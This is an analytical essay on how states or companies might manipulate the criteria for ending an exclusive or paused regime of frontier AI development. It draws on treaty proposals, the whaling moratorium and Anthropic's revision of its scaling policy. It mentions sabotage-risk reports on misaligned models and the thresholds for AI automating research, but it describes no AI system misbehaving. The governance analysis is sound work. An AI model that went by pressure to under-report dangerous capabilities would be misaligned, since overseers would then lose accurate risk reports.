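# Strategic manipulation of the criteria for ending an exclusive AI development arrangement

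## Exclusive AI development and the conditions for ending it

An exclusive AI development arrangement is an international agreement under which only one body may develop artificial intelligence beyond a set level, and all other companies and governments accept a ban on such work. Supporters argue that this is safer because competing developers have little room for caution, while a single supervised project could go slowly and stop when it ran into trouble. On that argument, the monopoly should end once other developers could build advanced AI safely, and someone would have to declare that this point had come.

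The incumbent members, the states that control the exclusive body and gain most from its monopoly, would have reasons to delay the end of the exclusivity. The excluded states, which the agreement bars from frontier development (work on the most advanced systems) and which have little or no control over the exclusive body, would have reasons to bring it forward. Both groups would therefore care a great deal about the exit criteria, the conditions that must hold before the exclusivity loosens or ends.

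No exclusive AI development arrangement exists, so evidence about how one might end comes from written proposals, formal models, the history of other treaties and tests of present AI systems. Any such agreement would need the consent of the United States and China, whose current diplomacy concerns much smaller steps. In September 2026 the White House announced a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and a channel for AI incidents (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026), but its science director, Michael Kratsios, said that the talks must not drift toward global governance (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). At a November summit in Shenzhen, Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi Jinping called for human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation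 as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). The US Treasury Secretary said afterwards that the two had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which put their next meeting in mid-December.

### The MAGIC proposal

The clearest proposal for an exclusive arrangement is the Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, has no agreed definition, but it roughly means AI that can do most of the work people do.) *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) describes a single, highly secure facility that would be the only place in the world where anyone could lawfully train advanced models. Everywhere else, signatories would outlaw training runs (the computations that produce a model) above a fixed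 size. The paper suggests a limit of 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps. Cloud-computing companies would block larger runs, governments would check each other's enforcement, and export controls on chips would put pressure on states that stayed out or broke the rules. Narrow systems, such as those for medical imaging or fraud detection, would stay legal.

The ban limits the size of training runs as a proxy for how capable the resulting models are. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that this link will weaken as better algorithms let developers get more capability from the same computation, so they propose lowering the limit over time. They do not discuss how this would affect ending the arrangement. Routine updates to keep pace with algorithms would extend the ban to smaller and smaller projects, and any loosening would need a separate decision.

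Hausenloy and colleagues want early, credible commitments to the ban that every nation can join, and they offer all members a share of the benefits, starting with scientific and medical results. Access to the research itself would be narrow. Researchers at the facility would pass security checks, work in separate compartments and sign non-disclosure agreements enforced by the threat of imprisonment. The consortium would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from signatory countries. Hausenloy and colleagues accept less inclusion in exchange for security. A government could therefore sign the treaty, obey the ban and receive its share of new medicines, yet still be an excluded state because it could not see the evidence on which the monopoly rests.

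The proposal includes safety tests. MAGIC would first build "provably safe" models about as capable as existing ones, then increase their capabilities slowly, stopping to wait for new evidence whenever it lacked proof of safety. Someone would have to verify that a scientific output posed no risk before its release, but the paper does not specify who. Work on general-purpose systems would begin only after the narrow ones had turned out to be sufficiently safe.

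All of these tests govern what the consortium itself may build and release. The paper has no clause that ends the monopoly, and the release tests could not serve as one without some addition. Suppose that MAGIC proves one of its systems safe and shares it with every member. Members would then have the system, but they would still be banned from training their own. A proof about one model, built by a selected team with its own methods, is little evidence of what a hundred other laboratories would build if the ban were lifted. An exit criterion would have to cover those laboratories as well.

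A treaty drafted from Hausenloy and colleagues' outline of MAGIC would have terms for starting the exclusive arrangement but none for ending it. It would be unfair to read this gap as a plan for permanent control, because they set aside political feasibility and legal detail and present MAGIC as one possible scenario that could lay the groundwork for longer-term regulation.

### Exit conditions in other proposals

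Others have written more about how agreements end, though mostly about agreements that bar everyone from building the AI. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing AI that would far outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The prohibition would last until there is strong public buy-in and broad scientific consensus that development will be done safely and controllably. According to The Nation Thailand's *Over 800 global tech leaders urge halt to development of superintelligent AI* (2025), the statement was released on 22 October 2025, when more than 800 AI experts and public figures had signed it.

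Both conditions are vague. The statement does not say how to measure a "broad" consensus, which scientists count, or whether the public is that of the leading AI states or of the whole world. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) reports the organisers' only figure, from a US poll in which 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. The poll measures one country's opinion about the first condition and would not show that the second had been met. The statement also says that the prohibition may not end before both conditions hold, but not that it must end once they do. A government that wished to keep the prohibition could therefore accept that both had been met and still keep it. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, called the proposal "not a ban or even a moratorium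 in the usual sense" and read it as a demand for adequate safety measures. On his reading, the proposal consists entirely of its conditions, so their vagueness matters more.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley which expects superintelligence on the present course to lead to human extinction, has gone further. In May 2025 Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, described a worldwide halt that would last until the field had "justified confidence" that progress could resume without catastrophic risk. They thought this might take decades. A full draft treaty followed in November. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, list four conditions for lifting the restrictions:

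1. a strong research field in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), with a record over years of solving its problems;
2. an established consensus that methods for aligning superintelligence work;
3. strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems;
4. a globally monitored AI development project that proceeds with due caution.

The list is tentative, since Scher and colleagues write that the conditions "may include" these four and that leaders might add others, such as remedies for unemployment or for the concentration of power. The list appears in their explanation of the treaty but not in the treaty's articles, which provide for unlimited duration and for amendment by consensus of a council that at first consists of the United States and China. If the draft came into force as written, the restrictions would continue by default unless the parties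 agreed otherwise.

Unlike MAGIC, the MIRI draft is a general halt. It bars everyone, including the United States and China, from training a model above 10²⁴ operations, and it also prohibits new algorithms that would advance the frontier. The leading states therefore bear the burden of waiting along with everyone else. The fourth condition could change that. A globally monitored project would have to build AI systems, and if the limits on everyone else stayed in place while it did, the end of the halt would be the start of an exclusive arrangement. Scher and colleagues do not settle whether the limits would stay. Finke (2026), discussing the same condition in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that they would.

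States would then face the problem of exit again, and this time some of them would have a monopoly to lose. Finke recognizes part of this problem. The joint project would still have to decide when to tighten or ease its own limits, though he thinks it could do so under much better conditions than rival companies can. He also doubts that states would be eager to create a body that might become more powerful than any one of them, so the condition might never be met. And if the agreement required a particular state to take part in the project, that state could keep the agreement in force by staying out.

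### Treaty precedents and types of condition

Finke's July 2026 workshop paper is the most direct treatment of exit so far. He assumes that the NATO states and China have agreed to cap training computation, with little beyond reputation to hold them to the agreement. Governments would relax it by raising the cap in steps. Finke distinguishes a relaxation condition, which triggers one step, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement permanently. An exit criterion can be either.

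He first looked for precedents. Four of his eight cases concern nuclear weapons and the missiles that carry them: the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the later treaty banning nuclear weapons outright. The others are the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, the Biological Weapons Convention, the Paris Agreement on climate change and, as one case, the two ozone agreements. None sets out specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. They have dates and escape clauses instead. START ran for 15 years with an option to extend. The Biological Weapons Convention has no end date, but a party may leave if "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk, and the nuclear and missile treaties use much the same wording.

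Escape clauses in arms control treaties have a poor record as tests of whether a treaty is still needed, because the state that wants to leave decides whether its own reasons are good enough. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, citing American hostility, and many other parties still do not recognise the withdrawal. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, arguing that it hindered American defences against terrorists and rogue states. Neither withdrawal depended on whether the danger that led to the treaty had passed.

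It is unclear how far these eight precedents apply to AI. The sample is small, and none of them gave a single body the sole right to develop a technology. Most deal with things that their parties expected to remain dangerous, so the drafters had little reason to describe how the arrangement could safely end. The survey supports the modest conclusion that whoever drafts an exit criterion for AI will have no tested model to copy.

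Finke then proposes four properties that a condition should have. It should be accurate, meaning that it holds if and only if the parties have dealt adequately with the risks. It should be verifiable, so that everyone can tell unambiguously whether it holds and can trust the evidence. It should preserve sovereignty, which in practice means leaving each state a plausible way out if its assessment changes. It should also have precedent. He ranks accuracy first, followed by sovereignty, verifiability and precedent, assuming that governments would fear advanced AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. If they feared it less, accuracy would matter less. He rates seven types of condition as follows:

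| Type of condition | What would ease the restrictions | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | All parties consent | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | A date passes without an extension | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Extraordinary events | One state withdraws and gives its reasons | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | AI already in use causes no serious harm | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
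| Global development project | A joint project comes into being | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | Safety research and society's defences reach an adequate level | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Later specification | The parties write the condition afterwards | N/A | N/A | High | Medium |

Only progress in preparedness gets a high mark for accuracy, and Finke says how to determine that progress is an open problem. The four types with high marks for verifiability all get lower marks for accuracy. He expects this trade-off to hold in general because progress in research or in society's resilience is hard to establish beyond dispute.

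Finke's ratings are his own judgement, and a few are questionable. He rates precedent low in the text but medium in the table for an agreement with no condition for ending it. He also rates the absence of incidents high on verifiability, even though he notes that it may be unclear whether an AI system, its user or its manufacturer caused a given harm.

For an exclusive arrangement, the most useful part of Finke's account is his requirement, placed under accuracy, that a condition track the true level of risk even under adversarial pressure. Companies with money at stake would work to satisfy the letter of a condition regardless of its purpose, and other actors might spend resources to keep the restrictions in place after safe development had become possible. For example, someone who wanted the ban to continue could stage AI incidents, while a fixed end date would give developers time to prepare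 a surge and lobbyists a date to organize around. Finke does not score the seven types separately for resistance to such pressure, and his ratings assume a cap that binds all the major powers alike, whereas under a monopoly the parties have more to gain from a wrong result.

### Two errors and three things to settle

An exit decision can end exclusivity while wider development is still too dangerous (premature opening) or keep the monopoly after the danger that justified it has passed (prolonged exclusivity). Scher and colleagues focus almost entirely on premature opening because they think it could lead to extinction and would be irreversible. Prolonged exclusivity also has economic costs. Finke expects signatories to believe that unrestricted AI would bring a large and lasting rise in economic growth, which a ban would prevent. Under an exclusive arrangement, most of that loss would fall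 on the states outside the project.

A little arithmetic shows how the errors pull against each other. It is an illustration and comes from none of the proposals. Let *p* be the probability, on the available evidence, that wider development would now be safe. Let *H* be the harm from opening too early and *C* the cost of staying closed when opening would have been safe. Opening has the lower expected loss when (1 − *p*)*H* is smaller than *pC*, that is, when

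*p* > *H* / (*H* + *C*).

If opening development too early is nine times as bad as delaying needlessly, the parties should open it once they are more than 90% sure that the conditions for ending exclusivity have been met. If it is 99 times as bad, they need to be more than 99% sure. Raising the bar makes premature opening less likely but prolonged exclusivity more likely, and only better evidence reduces both risks. How high to set the bar is not a purely technical question, because how bad each error is depends on what a government values.

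A workable exit rule needs a criterion that states what must be true, an evidentiary bar that sets how much proof is necessary and of what kind, and a judge. Finke lists several possible criteria under the heading of preparedness: mathematical proof that a class of AI systems meets its safety requirements, a model whose outputs researchers can explain completely from its internal workings, or a system that gives no harmful output when skilled people attack it. He recommends none in particular and regards none as sufficient alone.

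A trial described by Finke shows why the criterion and the bar need separate treatment. Paid testers spent some 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system give harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases, although many succeeded on some. When the developers opened a similar challenge to the public, several people beat all ten within five days. If a treaty had said only that "the system must resist attack on all ten cases", the system would have passed the first trial and failed the second. Any such test is a measurable substitute for safety, which nobody can measure directly, and the parties would have to agree in advance how much effort testers should put into beating it. An arrangement like MAGIC would add a further difficulty, because the exclusive body would hold nearly all the relevant systems and could decide who tested them.

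The choice of judge depends on the question the judge must answer. Finke considers a council of experts that would estimate the chance of catastrophe over, say, 25 years of unrestricted development. He expects governments to dispute its estimate, because they might be more or less cautious than the experts or might weigh mass unemployment differently against rogue AI. If the council answered narrower technical questions, governments would have less to dispute, but the answers would not settle whether unrestricted development is safe.

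None of the proposals settles all three of the criterion for ending exclusive development, the evidence required, and who decides whether the criterion is met. Hausenloy and colleagues require proof before release but set no standard of proof, name no verifier, and give no criterion for ending the monopoly. The superintelligence statement relies on scientific consensus both as evidence and as the way to decide whether that evidence is enough. Scher and colleagues give the fullest list of criteria but no measure for any of them, and their treaty text leaves the decision to the council. Finke would have a new organisation draft the criteria and the states accept or refuse them, which establishes who decides at the start but leaves the criteria for later.

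## How manipulation differs from honest disagreement about safety

Governments would argue about when to end an exclusive arrangement even if none of them had anything to gain from the answer. Calling one side's argument manipulation is a claim about its motive, so the word needs a careful definition. One workable definition is that a party manipulates an exit criterion when it influences the criterion, the evidence or the judgement for the sake of its private stake, and would act differently without that stake. A private stake is whatever the party stands to gain or lose from the end of exclusivity apart from the safety that everyone shares, such as income from the monopoly, a military advantage or the chance to build an AI industry at home.

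Both halves of the definition matter. Almost every government would have a stake, so having one does not show that a government is manipulating the criteria. An incumbent member that profits from the monopoly but would vote to keep it even without the profits is not manipulating them. Nor is it enough that a stake changes a government's behaviour. An excluded state that hopes to build an AI industry might fund a careful study of the criterion and find a real flaw that a state with no such hopes would never have looked for. Although its stake prompted the study, anyone can check whether the flaw is real.

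Under this definition, whether a government is manipulating the process does not depend on whether it is right about safety. A government can manipulate the process and still be correct that development has become safe, and an honestly cautious government can keep a monopoly going ten years too long. Manipulation also does not require lying. Officials whose budgets depend on the monopoly may sincerely come to find the evidence of safety weak. Such self-deception is a borderline case because nobody sets out to distort anything, but it can damage the exit decision as much as deliberate distortion and would be even harder for outsiders to prove.

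### Why the same demand can have different motives

Whether to open depends on *p*, the probability that wider development would be safe, and on how *H*, the harm of opening too early, compares with *C*, the loss from waiting needlessly. Honestly cautious and honestly optimistic governments disagree about *p*. They study the same tests, and one finds them less convincing. A change of values alters *H* or *C* without any change in the evidence. For instance, a government that had come to worry more about mass unemployment since it signed would see less benefit in opening and want more certainty first.

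Suppose that three governments all put *p*, the probability that opening is safe, at 95%. Government X thinks opening too early is nine times as bad as delaying needlessly, so it requires 90% and votes to open. Government Y thinks it is 99 times as bad, so it requires 99% and asks for more proof. Government Z agrees with X on every point but asks for more proof because the monopoly brings it a large income. Y and Z may submit identical memoranda listing the missing tests. Z has good reason to present its request as a safety concern, and Y can't quickly prove that its own concern is sincere. A demand to open at once is just as ambiguous, since it could come from a government that finds the evidence strong or from one that wants to sell AI.

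Ordinary bargaining is harder to separate from manipulation, because a bargainer also acts in its private interest. An incumbent member might say openly that it will accept a date for opening if the others guarantee its chip exports. It is then setting a condition for its consent and makes no claim about whether opening is safe. If it offers aid to another government in return for a vote that the criterion is unmet, that is manipulation, because it is buying a safety judgement. The distinction is less clear while states are still drafting the criterion, since anything they trade may end up in its wording. Openness helps at that stage, because if a state admits that it wants a strict criterion for commercial reasons, the others at least know that agreeing to it would be a commercial concession.

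### The whaling moratorium

The International Whaling Commission (IWC), the treaty body that sets catch limits for whales, voted in 1982 to set every commercial limit to zero from the 1985/86 season. The pause has now lasted forty years. The IWC's *Amendments to the Schedule of the International Convention* required members to keep the ban under review on the best scientific advice, and by 1990 at the latest to assess its effects on whale stocks and consider other catch limits. It set no condition that would end the ban. New limits would need a three-quarters majority, and without one the limits would stay at zero.

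Members of the International Whaling Commission (IWC) had mixed reasons for the whaling moratorium from the start. According to the IWC's *The 'moratorium'*, they could not agree on catch limits, partly because the science was too uncertain, but they also disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Better science could settle only the dispute over catch limits.

The Commission's Scientific Committee then spent more than eight years on the Revised Management Procedure, a formula for setting safe catches. It would forbid any catch from a population below 54% of its level before hunting, and it would set quotas that let populations climb above 70%. The committee, which had about a hundred members, backed it unanimously. At Kyoto in May 1993 the Commission declined to adopt it, and Philip Hammond, the British whale expert who chaired the committee, resigned. He said the reasons "were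 nothing to do with science, they were political", The Independent reported that June in *Head of whaling body quits over 'political move'*. According to the newspaper, the anti-whaling majority aimed to extend the moratorium indefinitely, however healthy the stocks.

Members could make an honest case for waiting. Hammond himself said that adopting the procedure would not have ended the moratorium, because members still had to debate whether whalers could kill humanely and what kind of observer scheme would stop them from exceeding their quotas. A reader answered him in a letter to The Independent (*Politics and science in the whaling debate*), objecting that the committee's computer simulations had not yet convinced anyone outside it.

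Doubts about the simulations cannot explain the delay that followed. The IWC's *Resolution 1994-5* (1994) noted that the committee had finalised the procedure and supplied data standards, survey guidelines and full documentation of the program. Attention then moved to a wider Revised Management Scheme, which was to cover the supervision of whalers as well as catch calculations. A year later Hansard (1995), the record of the British Parliament, noted little progress on the scheme. By the time of the IWC's *Annual Report of the International Whaling Commission 1999* (1999), the Commission had accepted the scientists' procedure but still had to settle inspection, observers and other matters first.

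Some governments would not have changed their minds whatever happened to the scheme. The UK Government's *The International Whaling Commission* opposes all whaling apart from limited aboriginal subsistence hunting. No count of whales could answer that objection, and no private stake is needed to explain it. The anti-whaling governments did have a political stake, because environmental groups at home were pressing them hard. But if their voters objected to killing whales, that stake came from the voters' values and can't be separated from them. Values explain the majority's conduct better than the political stake does. The majority was at fault for continuing to treat the matter as a scientific review after science had stopped being the main obstacle.

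Conservation groups and anti-whaling governments have also long alleged that Japan, a whaling nation, used development aid to bring small states into the Commission and secure their votes, which Japan has denied. If the allegation is true, Japan manipulated the judgement, even if it was right about the whales. New members had changed the balance before. The Commission had 14 members in 1972, when it rejected a call for a moratorium, and 37 attended the 1982 meeting that adopted one.

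In 2010 the Commission's leaders tried to settle the dispute through open bargaining. They acknowledged in a proposal (IWC, 2010) that members held very different views on whaling, and offered a ten-year interim period to negotiate over them. Members did not agree to the proposal. In 2018 the Commission declared that its purpose was to conserve whales and that it would protect them in perpetuity. Japan announced its withdrawal that December, complaining that the Commission had neglected its other stated goal of sustainable hunting, and left in 2019.

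Norway had less need to leave because the ban did not bind it. It had lodged a formal objection in time and never withdrew it, whereas Japan withdrew its own in stages in 1987 and 1988, as the IWC's *Amendments To The Schedule To The International Convention* records. An excluded state that signed an AI agreement because it was promised a review would be in Japan's position. The monopoly could still be in place decades later even if nobody had lied about the evidence.

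### Anthropic's removal of its commitment to pause

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, loosened a restriction, whereas the whaling majority kept one in place. In September 2023 it published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed it to have matching safeguards ready if a model reached a stated level of dangerous capability, or else to pause. On 24 February 2026 it replaced this policy with a version that no longer contains the commitment to pause. A company's voluntary policy is very different from a treaty, and Anthropic never had a monopoly. The case is still useful because Anthropic wrote the condition that restricted it, judged whether that condition was met, and could change it, much as incumbent members might.

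Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, the evidence was ambiguous. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies did not settle the matter, partly because more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Second, the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, some of the safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

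Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) puts most weight on competition. If one careful developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace of development, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The company therefore now separates what it will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that models lacked the relevant capabilities or that safeguards were on track. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to the company, since the old policy would then have required a pause or a slowdown. He did not think that the company had made unreasonable calls, so his account is evidence of the temptation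 to manipulate but not of actual manipulation. His remedy was to remove the penalty for an unwelcome finding so that staff could report risks more honestly, but this also means that such a finding no longer obliges anyone to stop.

Most critics accused Anthropic of breaking a promise. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, wrote in the comments on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, collected similar complaints, including one from the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who said that staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics and to recruit people who cared about safety. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, conceded that the company's early text and many of its employees' statements had made the commitments look much more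 ironclad than they were, and that this deserved criticism.

A broken promise is not always manipulation. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he still wanted the company to answer for having made the promise. Another commenter went further and pointed to the fortunes that Anthropic's leaders stood to make when the company went public. That is an allegation of private stake, and under the definition, we then have to guess what the company would have done without that stake. This is unusually hard to guess because losing ground to competitors would cost Anthropic money and, on the company's own argument, also make the world less safe. Without competitors, both reasons would disappear, so imagining that case cannot tell us which one motivated the company.

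### Observable tests of motive

Outsiders can't observe a party's motives directly, but they can check some of its conduct, such as whether it said in advance what would satisfy it. An honest sceptic can usually name the missing evidence and will stop objecting when it arrives. The anti-whaling majority does poorly on this test because the 1982 decision contained no list of conditions that the whaling states could complete. The later demands were not arbitrary, though, since Hammond had named observers as unfinished business in 1993 and a quota must be enforced to protect whales.

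Anthropic's written policy was better. It defined the nearer safeguards in detail but barely defined the later ones, and Anthropic always reserved the right to revise it. But the policy's exception for competitors widened over time. Williams and Freund trace the change in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer on course to cause a global catastrophe. The second version allowed it to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a threshold without equivalent ones. The third made matching the industry-wide standard conditional on what other developers did or on Anthropic having a clear lead.

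People may fail this test because they have learned something new, so failure is weak evidence of bad faith. Karnofsky argues that commitments about a fast-changing technology are hard to get right and can bind a company to the wrong thing. Passing is also weak evidence of good faith if a party can name a condition that it knows will not be met. Even people who try to pass can name conditions that are open to interpretation. In April 2026 thezvi promised to admit error in public if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost to itself. At the end of November the company announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model. He had not defined "extended" or "important", so whether the delay counts depends on how those words are read.

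A second source of evidence is whether a party applies its standard to itself. A government that objects to whaling because whales die slowly should object to every hunt that kills them slowly, including the subsistence hunt in Alaska, which the United States defends. Supporters of that exception reply that subsistence communities need the meat. The test is uninformative for most members of the majority, however, because they had no whalers for a strict standard to restrict.

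Anthropic's policy contains an open double standard. It recommends that developers of highly capable models make a strong argument that their systems will not cause catastrophe, but it does not commit Anthropic to always doing so. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) makes the related accusation that the company warns of the dangers of self-improving AI while racing to build it first. Anthropic responds that its standard is conditional for everyone. It promises to delay if it has a clear lead and cannot make the strong argument, or if all its relevant competitors can make that argument and it falls short of their precautions. This is a reasonable answer in principle, but Anthropic decides whether it has a clear lead, and it admits that it will often lack the information to tell.

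This test would have more force under an exclusive arrangement than in either case. The incumbents' own project would be running throughout, so excluded states could ask whether it had met the standard of evidence that the incumbents wanted to impose on everyone else. The incumbents might still honestly favor a higher standard for outsiders, since a hundred laboratories are harder to supervise than one, but they would have to explain how much higher and why.

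Whether a position changes with the evidence is also informative. The anti-whaling majority's hardly did. The Commission accepted the scientists' procedure but kept the catch limits at zero, which suggests that the majority's objection was not about the state of the stocks. Either a fixed value or a private stake could explain this. The case shows only that more evidence about whales would not have changed the majority's position, which is useful to anyone deciding what research to fund.

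In February, Anthropic loosened its rules even as the evidence of safety grew weaker. On 10 February, Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but noted that ruling this out was getting harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. Crossing the threshold would have obliged the company to write a case explaining how it had mitigated the risks from misaligned models. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that obligation.

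Karnofsky began to push for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before it came into force, so the timing was not as bad as it looks. He denies that any recent discovery about risk or regulation prompted it. Anthropic later moved towards caution. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by its chief executive (Amodei, 2026), argued that developers must slow the growth of AI capabilities, partly because AI had advanced so fast since the summer. The training delay followed in November. Amodei said that no security incident had caused it and that he would extend it if safety work had not progressed enough by January.

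An act that requires sacrifice is better evidence than an essay, but the sacrifice is hard to measure here. By delaying, Anthropic loses time in a race where American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. But its shares, which had begun trading eleven days earlier, rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Although one day's price does not show why investors bought, the rise shows that visible caution need not hurt a company's owners. The delay therefore cannot prove that Anthropic put safety ahead of its owners' interests.

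The remaining test is whether a party blocks others from gathering evidence. Someone who wants the truth has little reason to prevent an independent check, so obstruction is more suspicious than a demand for more proof. But obstruction can be honest when the research causes the harm that the restriction is meant to prevent. The whaling treaty lets governments license catches for science, and 136 of the 296 minke whales that Norway allowed its whalers to take in 1993 were licensed this way. In 1995 opponents of these catches passed a resolution that called for non-lethal methods and accepted killing for research only in the most exceptional circumstances. The resolution could not stop governments from licensing such catches, but it gave the Commission grounds to condemn the unnecessary ones and asked the Scientific Committee to review every programme against the same criteria. A party that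 only wanted to keep the state of the stocks uncertain would have had no reason to propose other ways of studying them.

Anthropic does better on this test than on the others. Its new policy requires regular reports on the risks of its models, including some used only internally, and the company later gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to internal data and staff. Williams and Freund still worry that Anthropic "will effectively be grading its own homework". The February policy requires outside review only for very capable models whose reports the company has heavily redacted, and it let the company choose the reviewer. Since April, a trust that helps oversee the company has had the power to approve the reviewer and to request reviews itself. This kind of outside access makes it riskier for a company to present false evidence, but it would not stop the company from rewriting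 the rule that the evidence is meant to trigger.

Incumbent members would have a sound reason to keep outsiders away from the most advanced models, because a stolen model could end the monopoly in the most dangerous way. They would also gain from excluding outsiders, so a refusal of access alone shows little about their motive. There would be stronger evidence of manipulation if excluded states offered to send inspectors whom the incumbents could vet and supervise on site, and the incumbents rejected that too without suggesting an alternative.

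## Why incumbent members might set a bar that cannot be reached

An incumbent government that turns inspectors away might be guarding a dangerous model or a profitable monopoly. The argument for suspecting the monopoly is that incumbent members would have both the motive and the means to set an evidentiary bar that nobody can reach. It has four premises:

1. Exclusivity benefits the incumbent members in ways that opening would end.
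2. The incumbents influence the exit criterion or the evidence for meeting it.
3. Outsiders cannot easily tell an excessively strict standard from a prudent one.
4. Nothing that pushes the incumbents towards opening is strong enough to outweigh the benefits of staying closed.

If all four are true, the incumbents can keep the monopoly without ever announcing that they mean to. They can promise to open development once it is safe and then ask for evidence that will not arrive. Economic theory and one historical monopoly, the satellite consortium Intelsat, support this argument.

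### Objections to the premises

A strict exit criterion could protect the benefits that incumbent members get from exclusivity. They could sell access to the best AI systems, equip their armed forces first, and decide which countries received new technology and on what terms. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed that a company can profit by making its competitors' business more expensive, even if they all survive, because they will then sell less or charge more. A costly standard has this effect if it burdens the competitors more than the company itself. An exit criterion would be an extreme case, since excluded states would have to meet it before they could compete at all, while the exclusive body was already operating.

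Delay would also harm incumbent members. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that about 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing. In his simplest model, which counts only people now alive, a successful launch raises their average remaining life from 40 years to about 1,400. In that model, launching increases life expectancy unless the risk that it kills everyone is above about 97%. Leaders who believed this would be unlikely to wait years for the sake of export income.

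But Bostrom is considering what people would lose without superintelligence, and incumbents would not face that loss. The exclusive body would keep building AI, so its members could have the new medicines without letting anyone else compete. They would lose only what competition would add, such as lower prices and a wider choice of systems. The objection is therefore much stronger against a general halt than against a monopoly.

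Incumbents would influence the criterion through their votes and the evidence through their possession of the systems. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in his own name, gives a reason why the evidence would be hard to share. He distinguishes simply halting AI progress ("red-lighting") from approving further steps once they are safe enough ("green-lighting"). Several governments would find it hard to green-light together without also sharing algorithms and other secrets. Carlsmith expects that governments would be difficult to persuade to do this, and that the need for it would create pressure towards centralised development. If a single exclusive body developed AI, outside states would have to accept or reject its safety reports without seeing the underlying data.

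Incumbents who can influence the criterion may still not control it. The parties could write it into the treaty at the start, when the incumbents still need other states to sign. Staff could leak unwelcome results, and independent scientists who cannot see the models could still point out that a demand makes no sense.

Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) illustrates the third premise, that strictness passes for prudence. Baptists in the American South wanted to stop liquor sales on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers wanted the same laws because legal shops then closed for a day, and they profited from the public case the Baptists made. Incumbent members could likewise rely on honest safety researchers who ask for more proof for their own reasons.

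Yandle's story explains who supports a rule, but a rule that bootleggers like can still be a good one. Amodei notes that his company's support for regulation has brought accusations of "regulatory capture", the use of rules to serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. His own plan for slower development makes the suspicion understandable. He writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work without sacrificing their commercial advantage or the United States' lead. Companies may agree to such a plan more readily because they give up little, but outsiders can then infer little about their motives from their agreement.

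Strictness also stops looking prudent after a while. A government that asks for one more study every year will lose the trust of those waiting, as the anti-whaling majority in the International Whaling Commission lost Japan's trust.

The most doubtful premise is that no opposing incentive is strong enough to stop incumbents from setting an unreachable bar. Excluded states could threaten to leave the agreement and build AI in secret. Companies in the incumbent states would want their business back. The incumbents would also have different interests. A state whose AI companies had led the field before the ban might expect to win an open race, while a state without such companies might have frontier AI only for as long as the exclusive body shared it.

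Members that would gain from a first step towards opening might still vote against it. Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin explain why in *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (2012), a theoretical paper about groups whose present decisions determine who will decide in future. Suppose that states A and B run the exclusive body and would both benefit from admitting C as a voting member. If B and C would then outvote A and license laboratories everywhere, which A regards as reckless, A will block C's admission. Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin find that groups often reject improvements for this reason. By the same reasoning, A might accept a first step that could not lead to the second, such as a licence for C without a vote.

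### A model of private stakes

A small model shows how large a private stake has to be before it matters. Suppose that opening development brings every party the same common benefit, that it also brings each party a private gain or loss, and that it carries some risk of a catastrophe which would cost all of them equally. A party then favours opening when

probability of catastrophe < (common benefit + private gain) / loss from catastrophe.

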